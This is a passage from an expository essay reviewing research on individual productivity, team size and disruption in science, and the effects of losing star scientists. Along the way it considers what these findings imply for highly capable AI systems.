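Even a correct ratio of best to worst would tell us little about the gap between the best programmer and an average one. The ratio also grows with the number of people tested, since a larger group is more likely to include someone extremely slow. Prechelt therefore collected data on 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, and compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. The slower person usually took about twice as long. Some participants may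 have finished quickly by doing worse work, so differences in time are not purely differences in skill.

Nichols (2020), in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, asked whether the same people were fast every time. He used records from a training course in which 494 programmers, most of them professionals, each completed the same ten exercises in C. On a single exercise, the slowest person could take 55 times as long as the fastest. But about half of the variation came from the same person doing better on some exercises than on others. Of the 494 programmers, 482 were faster than average at least once and 415 were slower than average at least once. Even after ten exercises, Nichols could say only that programmers who ranked in the top 5% probably truly belonged in the top 20%.

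Like Sackman and colleagues, Nichols found that the extremes were mostly slow people. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen (2023) instead found a long tail of very productive people. The results differ mainly because Nichols measured hours per task and Jørgensen measured tasks per hour. Suppose three programmers take 2, 4 and 8 hours to do the same task. The slowest is furthest from the middle in hours per task. In an eight-hour day, they would complete 4, 2 and 1 such tasks, so the fastest is furthest from the middle in tasks per day.

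Jørgensen's four data sets cover 21 programming tasks. On average, the more productive half of developers worked 2.44 times as fast as the other half, and the top 20% would produce about 40% of the output if everyone put in the same effort. In the two data sets where he could check, a little over a third of the variance came from variation in the same person's performance. He concludes that the lasting differences between developers are considerably smaller than the observed ones.

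Workplace records show a larger gap. Jørgensen cites a study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on one company's software over 12 years. The most productive quarter of the programmers completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%, which is more than 16 times an equal share. But some programmers worked on the software only part of the time, so these figures partly reflect the hours each person spent on it.

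Comparisons of speed also leave out people who can't do the task. In one of Jørgensen's data sets, 100 professional developers attempted five short tasks, and he counted only solutions of acceptable quality. On one task 96 people succeeded, while on the hardest only 15 did. Among those 15, the faster half was just 1.18 times as fast as the slower half. The other 85 failed, so this small gap in speed understates how much the developers differed in skill.

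When only the best attempt matters, a very capable AI system might be worth more than a thousand good programmers on a problem that none of them can solve, even if it is only a few times faster than one of them on ordinary work. Ratios of human working speed cannot show how common such problems are.

### Ability among the most able

If extra ability stopped mattering beyond some point, a system smarter than the best people might gain little from being smarter. The best-known evidence against such a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. It identified gifted children at about the age of 12 or 13 using the SAT, a test designed for college applicants several years older. The test was hard enough to distinguish between children who would all have scored nearly perfectly on a test for their own age.

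David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed these children into adulthood. Even within the top 1% of ability, those in the highest quarter were more likely than those in the lowest to earn a doctorate, publish scientific research and hold a patent. Part of the difference may come from the universities and mentors available to high scorers, but nothing in the results suggests that ability stops mattering once someone is in the top 1%.

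Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, seem to find the opposite. They compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive ability test taken at military conscription. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

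The two results are compatible because the researchers selected people differently. Lubinski and Benbow started with able children and looked at what they achieved, while Keuschnigg and colleagues started with high earners and looked at their ability. Suppose 100 people of exceptional ability each have a 10% chance of reaching a top salary, and 1,000 people of good ability each have a 5% chance. The exceptional people are twice as likely to succeed, but 50 of the 60 top earners will come from the larger group. The Swedish study shows that test scores are a poor guide to who earns the most among the highly paid, but extra ability could still improve a person's chances of reaching a top salary.

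Chief executives fit the same pattern. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used conscription tests for more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Those traits are well above average but not rare, since for each large-company chief executive, more than a hundred other male managers had a better combination of them than the median one did.

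A country with many people in the top 5% and few large companies will always have more suitable candidates than chief executive jobs. Experience, contacts, ambition and timing help decide who is appointed, and the tests at 18 measured few of these. A company that replaced its chief executive with a higher scorer might gain nothing, or a great deal if the job had been too hard for the previous one.

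Pay, patents and test scores measure different things. A test score measures how well someone solved a set of problems before their career began. Patents record inventions, but only in fields where people patent their work, and many turn out to be worthless. Pay depends on what an employer can earn from the work and on the employee's bargaining position. A mathematician could have an exceptional test score and prove an important theorem but hold no patents and earn less than an average banker.

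An AI system that outscores every human on a test has therefore shown only one of these things, and might still lack the experience that a chief executive draws on. But the Swedish plateau doesn't show that AI would level off too, since it describes people who compete for a limited number of well-paid positions.

### Small differences in large firms

A tiny difference in ability can be valuable if it affects something large enough. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier modelled a market in which the largest firms hire the most talented chief executives. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%.

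A 0.016% gain in value is worth $16 million to a company worth $100 billion, but only $16,000 to one worth $100 million, which is less than the cost of searching for a new executive. In the model, the top executive earns over 500% more than the 250th, although their difference in talent is tiny. This is Rosen's superstar effect, with firm size in place of audience size.

Gabaix and Landier inferred the differences in executives' talent from pay and firm size, without observing companies swap executives. They assumed that firms compete for talent and pay what it is worth to them. If executives can influence their own pay, the estimate could be wrong. If it is roughly right, an AI model that makes slightly better decisions than its rivals could also be worth millions of dollars to a large firm, provided the firm lets it make those decisions.

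### Cumulative advantage

A small lead can also grow over time. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. A scientist who becomes known early gets more citations, better students and larger grants, which make the next success easier. Two equally able people can then end up producing very different amounts because one of them was lucky early on.

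Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested part of this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

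Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so song quality could not explain the differences between worlds. Downloads were more unequal when people could see what others had chosen, and different songs became hits in different worlds. One song ranked 26th when people chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

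Choosing free music is very different from hiring staff, but scientific credit shows a similar pattern. Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, used each author's habitual typesetting commands in the source files to estimate who had contributed most to scientific papers. They estimated who got the credit from patterns of citation. A longer career predicted credit more strongly than being the main contributor did. In teams of six, the first author did 42% more of the work than the last author and received 13% less of the credit. However, the typesetting commands show who wrote the paper, and an older colleague may have supplied the idea.

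*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) followed the careers of 545 Nobel laureates and found that the average impact of their papers fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize, then recovered within four years. Many laureates had moved to new topics, and their fame did not make up for the change.

The laureates also stood out long before they won. In their first five years of publishing, they wrote almost twice as many papers as other scientists who had started in the same field in the same year, and they published papers in the most cited 1% at more than six times the rate. Counting papers alone would have missed most of the difference. Li and colleagues did not match the two groups for ability or university, so the gap could reflect early advantages as well as talent.

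Jørgensen found no sign of cumulative advantage among programmers. If productive developers kept pulling ahead, the gaps between developers should be widest among the most experienced, but the gaps did not grow consistently with experience in either of the two data sets he could check. Experienced developers were not faster on average either. However, cumulative advantage seems to work mainly through opportunities such as better projects or more help, and a good reputation could not bring these to his participants because they all had the same tasks.

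An AI company can gain from early success in the same way, because revenue from customers pays for more chips and better models. Its later lead would then be real, even if its first success was partly luck.

### Skill, luck, position and equipment

Differences in how much people produce reflect at least four things, including skill, which is what people usually want to measure. Luck also accounts for part of any single result, so Nichols needed ten exercises to learn even roughly who was good.

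A person's position determines how many chances they get. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted failures as well as successes, including errors in baseball, lost balls in basketball and yellow cards in football. The failures were heavy-tailed too, and the stars often had some of the highest counts. One likely reason is that players who are always on the field have more chances both to score and to make mistakes. O'Boyle and Aguinis tried to reduce these differences in opportunity by comparing baseball players in the same position and, in some tests, athletes on the same team in a single season. In the single-season tests of failures, the power law still fitted better for 52 of 67 teams.

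Politicians have no season over which to compare their output, but they can be compared by the number of terms they serve. Of the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, 173 had served more than 13 terms, whereas a bell curve predicts at most 13 people. Some of them were surely skilled politicians, but a representative whose district always votes for the same party can stay in office for decades without being skilled.

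Equipment is easy to mistake for skill because it usually stays with the person who uses it. The fastest programmer in the 1968 experiment had a terminal and a high-level language, and for years people quoted the resulting ratio as a measure of talent. People could make the same mistake with AI, because doubling the number of chips that run a model can double its total output without changing its ability.

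## Teams and individuals in science

Measures of individual output don't show what happens when people of unequal ability work together. Science offers the most evidence on this because papers and patents list their authors, which lets researchers follow one person through many teams. Citations in later papers give a rough measure of how each project turned out.

### The growth of teams

In 1955 the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors, and by 2000 it had 3.5. Expensive equipment explains part of the change in laboratory sciences, but teams also spread in fields that need little equipment. The share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% in mathematics and from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

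Team papers also attract more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. The change was greatest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, these were more likely to come from solo authors than from teams. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations lowers the ratio of team to solo citations by only about 5 to 10%.

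These ratios compare papers, but a team paper takes more people. If four scientists spend a year on one paper that gets 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, they earn fewer citations than if each had written a solo paper. Working in a team can therefore lower the total and still be the better choice when only the best result counts. The comparison is rough because most co-authors work on several papers at once.

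The economist Benjamin Jones (2021), in *The Rise of Research Teams*, attributes the shift towards teams to the growth of knowledge. As more becomes known, each researcher can master a smaller part of it, so people specialise and need colleagues to cover what one person once could. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He also points out that teamwork has drawbacks, such as dividing credit and making it harder to see who deserves it.

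The burden of knowledge should limit AI much less than it limits human scientists. A language model learns from the literature of every field, so a very capable system would not need a chemist to explain the chemistry in a biology problem. If narrow expertise is the main reason for large teams, one such system could replace a group of specialists wherever their work depends on published knowledge. It would still lack what they know from practice, such as how to keep a difficult cell culture alive.

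### Giants and ordinary scientists

The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that science advances through the work of many ordinary researchers, on which the famous ones depend. The opposing view is named after Isaac Newton, who wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. If that view is right, a few outstanding researchers could do most of the important work.

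The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists cited. Even little-known physicists mostly cited the work of a small elite. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a broader test on papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. If Ortega was right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should cite earlier work of moderate impact equally. Instead, the highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more than the moderately cited papers did, which supports Newton.

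Both tests rely on reference lists, which omit many contributions. Scientists rarely cite the technician who fixed the instrument or the colleague whose failed experiment saved them a year. They may also cite a famous paper because their readers will recognise it. A paper on a busy topic also has more highly cited work to refer to and more readers who might cite it, even if it owes nothing in particular to a leading scientist.

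Neither test can show what would happen if ordinary scientists stopped working. If hundreds of astronomers collect the measurements that one theorist needs to discover a law, later papers may cite only the theorist. Without ordinary scientists, a few brilliant AI systems could run short of material to work with, unless copies of them also did the routine research.

### When a strong author works with a weaker one

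Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, estimated how the abilities of co-authors combine, using 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They gave each person an index of the citations that person's work tends to attract, allowing for who the co-authors were. They then used the generalised mean to predict the citations of joint work. For two authors with indices a₁ and a₂, the prediction is

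y = β[(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ)

The team advantage, β, measures how much two equally able people gain by working together. For papers, the median estimate of ρ was −1.49, and the advantage of a two-person team was 2.05. Two equally able authors can therefore expect about twice the citations that either would get alone. In an unequal pair, the weaker author has far more influence on the result because ρ is negative.

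If a median author, with an index of 1.32, works with an author at the 95th percentile, with an index of 23.07, the prediction is about 4.3 citations. Raising the two indices to the power −1.49 gives 0.661 and 0.009, which average 0.335. Raising that average to the power 1/(−1.49) converts it back to the original scale, giving 2.08, which is then multiplied by 2.05. The stronger author could expect 23 citations alone and 47 with an equal partner.

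The median author gains from this pairing, which is expected to receive 4.3 citations, compared with 1.3 alone and 2.7 with another median author. A partner with an even higher index would add almost nothing, since even an infinite index would raise the prediction only from 4.27 to 4.31. To do as well in a pair as alone, the stronger author would need a partner with an index of about 8, six times the median.

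The prediction is for a single paper, though, and a strong author with helpers may finish more papers. At 4.3 citations each, six joint papers would receive more citations in total than one solo paper. The stronger author would gain from working with median partners if each joint paper took less than about a fifth as long as a solo one. Many laboratory heads seem to work this way. They gain by applying their skill to more papers, as an expert who answers only the hard questions can help with more problems.

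The estimate also depends on who chooses to work with whom. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that authors tend to team up with people whose indices are close to their own, so very unequal pairs are unusual. A professor might write with a student as part of the student's training and keep the best ideas for other papers. The low citations would then reflect the choice of project, and the formula would exaggerate the harm done by a weaker partner. But if strong authors agree to work with weaker ones only when the idea is unusually good, a random unequal pair would do even worse than the formula predicts. Following the same people from team to team helps to separate their abilities, but it doesn't remove the effect of these choices. A collaborator's sudden death comes closer to removing it, because the collaboration ends for reasons unrelated to the work.

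Citations are also an imperfect measure of scientific value. They reflect how much other authors use or notice a paper, so a convenient laboratory method can receive thousands of citations while a deep theorem in a small field may get twenty. The estimate of ρ therefore describes what affects the attention a paper receives. A single flaw in the data or a badly written argument could limit that attention however good the idea is, which would explain why the weaker author matters so much. When a problem has a clear answer that anyone can check, one excellent solver may be enough, and a negative ρ would be misleading.

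If a very capable AI system worked with people the way human co-authors work together, an average partner would hold it back, as in Kremer's O-ring model. But human co-authors usually divide the work and don't redo each other's parts. A system that could redo its partner's analysis overnight would be much less limited by a weak partner, and ρ would be higher.

According to *Two sides of the same coin*, a star inventor raises the technological impact of a team's inventions but lowers their novelty. One suggested reason is that stars have a reputation to protect and prefer to stay with technologies they know. The same trade-off between impact and novelty comes up in research on team size.

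### Do small teams have more original ideas?

A citation count does not distinguish a paper that starts a new line of research from one that completes an old one. The disruption index is an attempt to do this. It measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier papers it built on:

D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. The index runs from −1, when every later paper that cites the work also cites its references, to 1, when no later paper cites the references.

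Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They illustrate it with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality and scores 0.86, because later authors mostly cite it without its references. The other reported an experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s. It scores −0.58, because later authors nearly always cite the original predictions as well. A low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant, since the condensate work won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

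In all three kinds of work, disruption fell as teams grew. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. Teams of ten, however, were 50% more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers. Disruption also fell with team size when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, so the pattern does not arise just because original people prefer small teams. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas. But small teams with money from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that how a team gets its funding may matter as much as its size.

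Wu and colleagues mostly report percentiles, which make the differences look larger than they are. Review articles have an average score of −0.0009, at about the 46th percentile. The original research they review averages 0.0008, at about the 77th. A difference of less than 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore moves a paper up about 30 percentiles.

### The effect of longer reference lists

Large teams also cite more references, and the length of a reference list directly affects the disruption index. Suppose 20 later papers cite a work. Twelve cite none of its references, and eight cite at least one. Another 30 papers cite its references but not the work itself, so its disruption index is (12 − 8)/50, or 0.08.

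Now suppose the paper had twenty more references and were otherwise unchanged. Five of the twelve papers in N_F happen to cite one of the added references, so they move to N_B. Another 130 papers cite the added references but not the paper itself, which raises N_R to 160. The score becomes (7 − 13)/180, or about −0.03, although the discovery and its influence are the same. As the list grows further, N_R makes the denominator so large that the score stays close to zero whatever the paper contains.

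In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analysed about 47 million papers. The average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at around 11 references, and levelled off near zero after about 30. The same pattern appeared when they shuffled the citations at random, which removes any real disruption. Papers with similar numbers of references had similar scores whether their teams were large or small.

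Researchers disagree about how to correct for this. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli compared papers while holding the numbers of references and citations constant, and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but traced it to counting only citations from the first five years. Papers by small teams often take longer to attract citations. When Lin and colleagues used the same statistical model with a window of ten years or more, larger teams were again less disruptive. They also scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and after twenty, and the result changed in the same way, so the choice of papers does not explain the change.

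Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried every combination of the choices on which the two sides differed, including the version of the index, the citation window, and whether to compare each scientist only with themselves. Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant fall in disruption with team size and 38 a significant rise. Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, such as those with a five-year window or no control for citations. Of the 60 that remained, 58 showed a significant fall and none a significant rise.

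The effect was tiny, however. In the average model, going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation. The difference between a median author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30%, so who was on the team mattered far more than its size. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that large and small teams contribute about equally. They studied 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, and assumed, without testing, that the disruption index is a valid measure.

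They were undecided about whether to hold the number of references constant. If large teams cite more simply because more people suggest references, the difference is a distortion that researchers should remove. But a paper with a radically new idea may have few earlier works to cite. The paper that introduced the h-index, now a standard measure of scientists' output, cited only six works. If small teams cite less because they depart further from earlier work, adjusting for the number of references also removes some of the originality the index is supposed to detect.

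In the first of two corrections, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size whether they counted citations for two years or thirty, so the length of the citation window cannot explain their result.

Random deletion could overcorrect, though. A single author who lists ten references has probably chosen the ten most relevant. If a team lists forty and a computer deletes thirty at random, most of the team's closest predecessors will disappear. Later papers that cite both the team's work and one of those predecessors will then seem to cite the team's work without its predecessors. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they treat the exercise as a diagnosis rather than as proof that larger teams cause more disruption.

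Their second correction is a new measure that calculates disruption against one reference at a time and averages the results, so adding references no longer automatically lowers the score. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie tested the new measure on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. It ranks a randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard index. For the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, the new measure ranks the recognised paper higher 95% of the time, compared with only 26% for the standard index, which is worse than chance.

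Part of this success may come from citations alone. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a work, 100 of them also cite one of its references, and another 100 papers cite only the reference. The work's score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,100, or 0.73. If only ten papers cite the work, one of them also cites the reference, and 100 others cite only the reference, the score is (9 − 1)/110, or 0.07. In both cases, a tenth of the papers citing the work also cite the reference, but the more cited work scores ten times as high. Prize-winning papers are usually highly cited, and larger teams attract more citations, so the new measure could give both high scores without measuring originality. Leibel and Bornmann held citations constant for this kind of reason.

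The two sides also disagree about the size of the teams behind Nobel Prize-winning papers. Wu and colleagues report that small teams wrote more than their share of these papers. Huang and Xie compared them with other papers from the same area and decade and found the reverse, with prize-winning papers averaging 6.45 authors and the others 2.22. A few very large collaborations can raise an average like this, so it may not describe the typical prize-winning paper.

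The evidence here gives little support to a general rule that small teams have the original ideas and large teams only develop them. If such a difference exists, it is small, and its direction depends on how researchers measure it. The rule would also be a poor guide to how many copies of an AI model should work on a problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams avoid risk because they need steady funding and success, and that people in large groups are more likely to reject outside views. Copies of a model have no salaries or careers to protect, although their shared errors could narrow the range of ideas they try.

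### How many people should do the thinking

A long author list doesn't show how many people contributed ideas, since some authors only ran the experiments or supplied materials. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, separated these roles using statements of who had done what, which the journal publisher PLOS asked authors to provide. In 141,550 papers, mostly in medicine and biology, they classed everyone who had "conceived and designed the experiments" as a thought leader. On average, just over half of a paper's authors had this role.

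Allowing for team size, field and the authors' experience, citations in the first five years were highest when about 70% of the team were thought leaders, or two people in a team of three and seven in a team of ten. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that a team with 70% thought leaders gets only about 4% more citations than one with 20%, and 1.4% more than one in which everybody helps to design the study.

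Teams with a larger share of thought leaders also tended to write less disruptive papers. Raising that share from 20% to 70% lowered the predicted disruption score by just under four percentiles, which could be a very small change in the underlying index. Zhao and colleagues then matched similar teams to better estimate the causal effect. Teams with more than 80% thought leaders received about 0.9 more citations than teams with at most 20%, while the average paper received 20. The difference was only weakly significant.

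The contribution statements may be inaccurate, because a senior author can be credited with an idea out of courtesy. If they are roughly right, a team loses few citations by leaving the ideas to one or two members, and a group that relied on one very capable AI system would work in much the same way. However, teams choose who designs their experiments, and they probably leave the job to one person mainly when that person is good at it.

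## What happens when a leading scientist is lost

Because scientists choose their partners, co-authorship records alone cannot show how much a star adds to other people's work. Comparing the same people before and after a partnership ends can also mislead, because partners often separate when a project has stopped producing results. A sudden death avoids this problem because its timing is unrelated to the research. Death also ends the partnership completely, whereas a star who changes employer can keep writing with old colleagues. Political dismissals can be informative too. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors in 1933 regardless of the quality of their research.

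Scientists' output changes as they age, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of a star's death. Suppose a star dies and their collaborators go from 10 papers a year to 9, while similar scientists whose star lived go from 10 to 9.7. Without the death, the collaborators would probably have published 9.7 papers too, so they lost 0.7 papers a year, or about 7%. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both groups' output was following the same trend before the death.

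### What collaborators lose

From 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. In *Superstar Extinction*, they report that these stars had on average published about 140 papers and had 47 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, which gave 5,267 pairs of a star and a surviving collaborator. For 96% of the collaborators, they found a match at a similar career stage and with a similar publication rate who had worked with a star who lived.

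After the death, the collaborators' output fell by about 8% relative to their matches, with papers in highly cited journals given more weight to adjust for quality. The loss of a coauthor explains only part of this fall, because output still fell by about 5% when Azoulay and colleagues left out every paper written with the star. As a check, they assigned false death dates to stars who had lived and found no effect on those stars' collaborators.

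The loss became statistically clear only three or four years after the death and showed no sign of fading, whereas grief would more likely cause an early drop that fades. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators take several years to use up a star's last ideas, and that many feel the loss only when they next apply for a grant.

These collaborators had typically written only one paper with the star, and their last joint paper was nine years old on average. Those who had worked with the star often or recently lost slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Losing the star's work on joint papers therefore can't explain the whole effect.

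Losses were greater for collaborators whose research was more similar to the star's. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and 6% for the rest. Losses were no greater when the star had sat on a government grant panel or when the collaborator was a former student, as might be expected if stars helped by steering grants or introductions towards their collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars were a source of ideas, although they call the case circumstantial and cannot rule out other kinds of influence, such as speaking to a journal editor on a collaborator's behalf.

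Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied how the unexpected deaths of 63 eminent life scientists between 1995 and 2008 affected their co-authors, using 9,263 pairs of an eminent scientist and a co-author. They treated two scientists as close if they published in journals that cite similar work. Compared with co-authors at a middle distance, the closest lost about 18% of their journal-weighted output, while the most distant had no clear loss. In number of papers, however, the closest lost 11% and the most distant lost 13.5% relative to the middle group, which showed no significant change.

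One explanation is that close co-authors lose a source of good ideas, while distant ones lose a skill they lack themselves. A cancer researcher whose statistician dies might have just as many good ideas but finish fewer papers. The evidence for this pattern is inconclusive, because a formal test could not rule out that losses rise or fall steadily with distance.

The average star had 47 collaborators, so a 5 to 8% loss in their output adds up to roughly what two and a half to four of them would normally produce. That is a lot for one person to add to other people's work, especially since more than a quarter of the collaborators were themselves part of the scientific elite. But a few more good scientists could match that amount, if all that matters is the total.

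This sum leaves out the work the star would have done, except for papers with these collaborators. It also leaves out students who never joined a medical faculty and the star's earlier contributions. Since a small share of scientists receives a large share of citations, the star's own unwritten papers could easily be the larger loss.

### Newcomers to the field

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They followed 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived. The main results held whether the death was sudden or followed a long illness.

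Each subfield consisted of a paper from the star's laboratory and all the papers that the medical database PubMed rated as similar in content. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz led 12 papers in the five years before his death in 2003, so he had 12 subfields. One, on how budding yeast forms spores, contained 72 related papers. Defining subfields by content rather than by co-authorship let the researchers count work by people who had never met the star.

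Excluding the star's own papers, the study found that previous collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield after the death, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so their decline removed roughly 2% of the subfield's output, while the others added almost 8%. Overall, output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Both changes grew over time, and five years after the death the other scientists' extra work fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

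The new papers were also unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1% in medicine and biology, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily young. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from outside the subfield, and rarely overturned what was already known.

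These results suggest that a star can both supply a field with ideas and keep it working in one direction. While alive, the star gives collaborators good problems and methods. Outsiders with a different approach would have to compete with the best-known person in the field, so they may prefer to work on something else. When the star dies, collaborators lose their source of ideas, and outsiders no longer have to compete with the star.

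A star's reputation seems to have kept outsiders away more than control over money or journals did. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4% after the death of a less cited one. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a government grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal.

In some subfields, the star's collaborators may have kept outsiders away even after the star died. In the subfields of the most cited stars, outsiders' output rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently served on grant panels, and did not rise where more of them had. Azoulay and colleagues treat these results as correlations, because the subfields could differ in other ways.

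Planck's remark only partly fits the results. He was describing an old generation that would not change its mind, but most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. When an older star died, the change was small and uncertain. Outsiders may have already begun to prepare for an older scientist's retirement, although the study does not test this.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

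If stars mainly help people who work on similar topics, losing one might have little effect on colleagues in the same department. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, tested this among physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities, using the dismissals of 1933. The scientists who stayed did not become less productive when their departments lost colleagues, even very good ones. Similarly, in *Superstar Extinction*, collaborators at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere.

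An early version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that PhD students did depend heavily on the quality of their department's professors, and that established professors depended heavily on having strong co-authors. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, about four times the 0.05 reduction from losing 10% of its facilities. Departments later recovered from the damage to facilities, but the reduction from losing scientists lasted.

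Waldinger's later study measures the output of whole departments, so it captures the loss of the dismissed scientists' work even though the remaining scientists were as productive as before. The most likely reason the loss lasted so long is that universities could not hire equally good replacements. The departments may also have trained fewer good students to become the next generation of professors.

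A more recent war shows a similar pattern. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that the loss of scientists seemed to explain the fall in Ukrainian research after Russia's full-scale invasion more than the loss of facilities did. Their data cover only the early part of the war and cannot show how long the loss will last.

However, some equipment is as hard to replace as people. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and similar events at research institutions in Europe and North America. The heads of the damaged laboratories later published 16% fewer papers than similar scientists elsewhere, and on average they had not recovered even after 20 years.

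The lasting damage came from losing things that scientists had made themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. This would explain why bombed departments recovered, though a department, unlike an individual scientist, can also recover by hiring new people.

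Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that scientists with older laboratories tended to recover from losing specialised equipment by changing research direction. A valuable collection of specimens, like a dominant colleague, can keep scientists on a topic after better topics have appeared.

For AI, these results separate the loss of knowledge from the loss of physical research materials. A company that loses a data centre can run the same model elsewhere if it still has the weights and enough chips, so it would not lose the model's knowledge the way a university loses a professor's. But a very capable system that depended on a unique strain of mice would lose years of work if a fire killed them, just as a human scientist would.

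### When an ordinary partner dies

Researchers who study only the deaths of star scientists cannot tell whether the lasting losses are specific to stars. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studied inventors in general, using American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. A 2015 version of the study used the premature deaths of 4,714 inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%.

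The patent figure is larger than the 5 to 8% for star scientists' collaborators, but this does not mean that ordinary inventors matter more. Patents differ from papers, and many of the star scientists' collaborators had not worked with them for years. The result does show that a lasting loss to collaborators is not by itself evidence that the person they lost was a genius.

Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other as they worked together. The researchers call this team-specific capital. For instance, two inventors may know which of each other's hunches to trust, and neither can use that knowledge with a new partner. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption at the inventors' firms and the loss of help from a more accomplished partner as the main cause.

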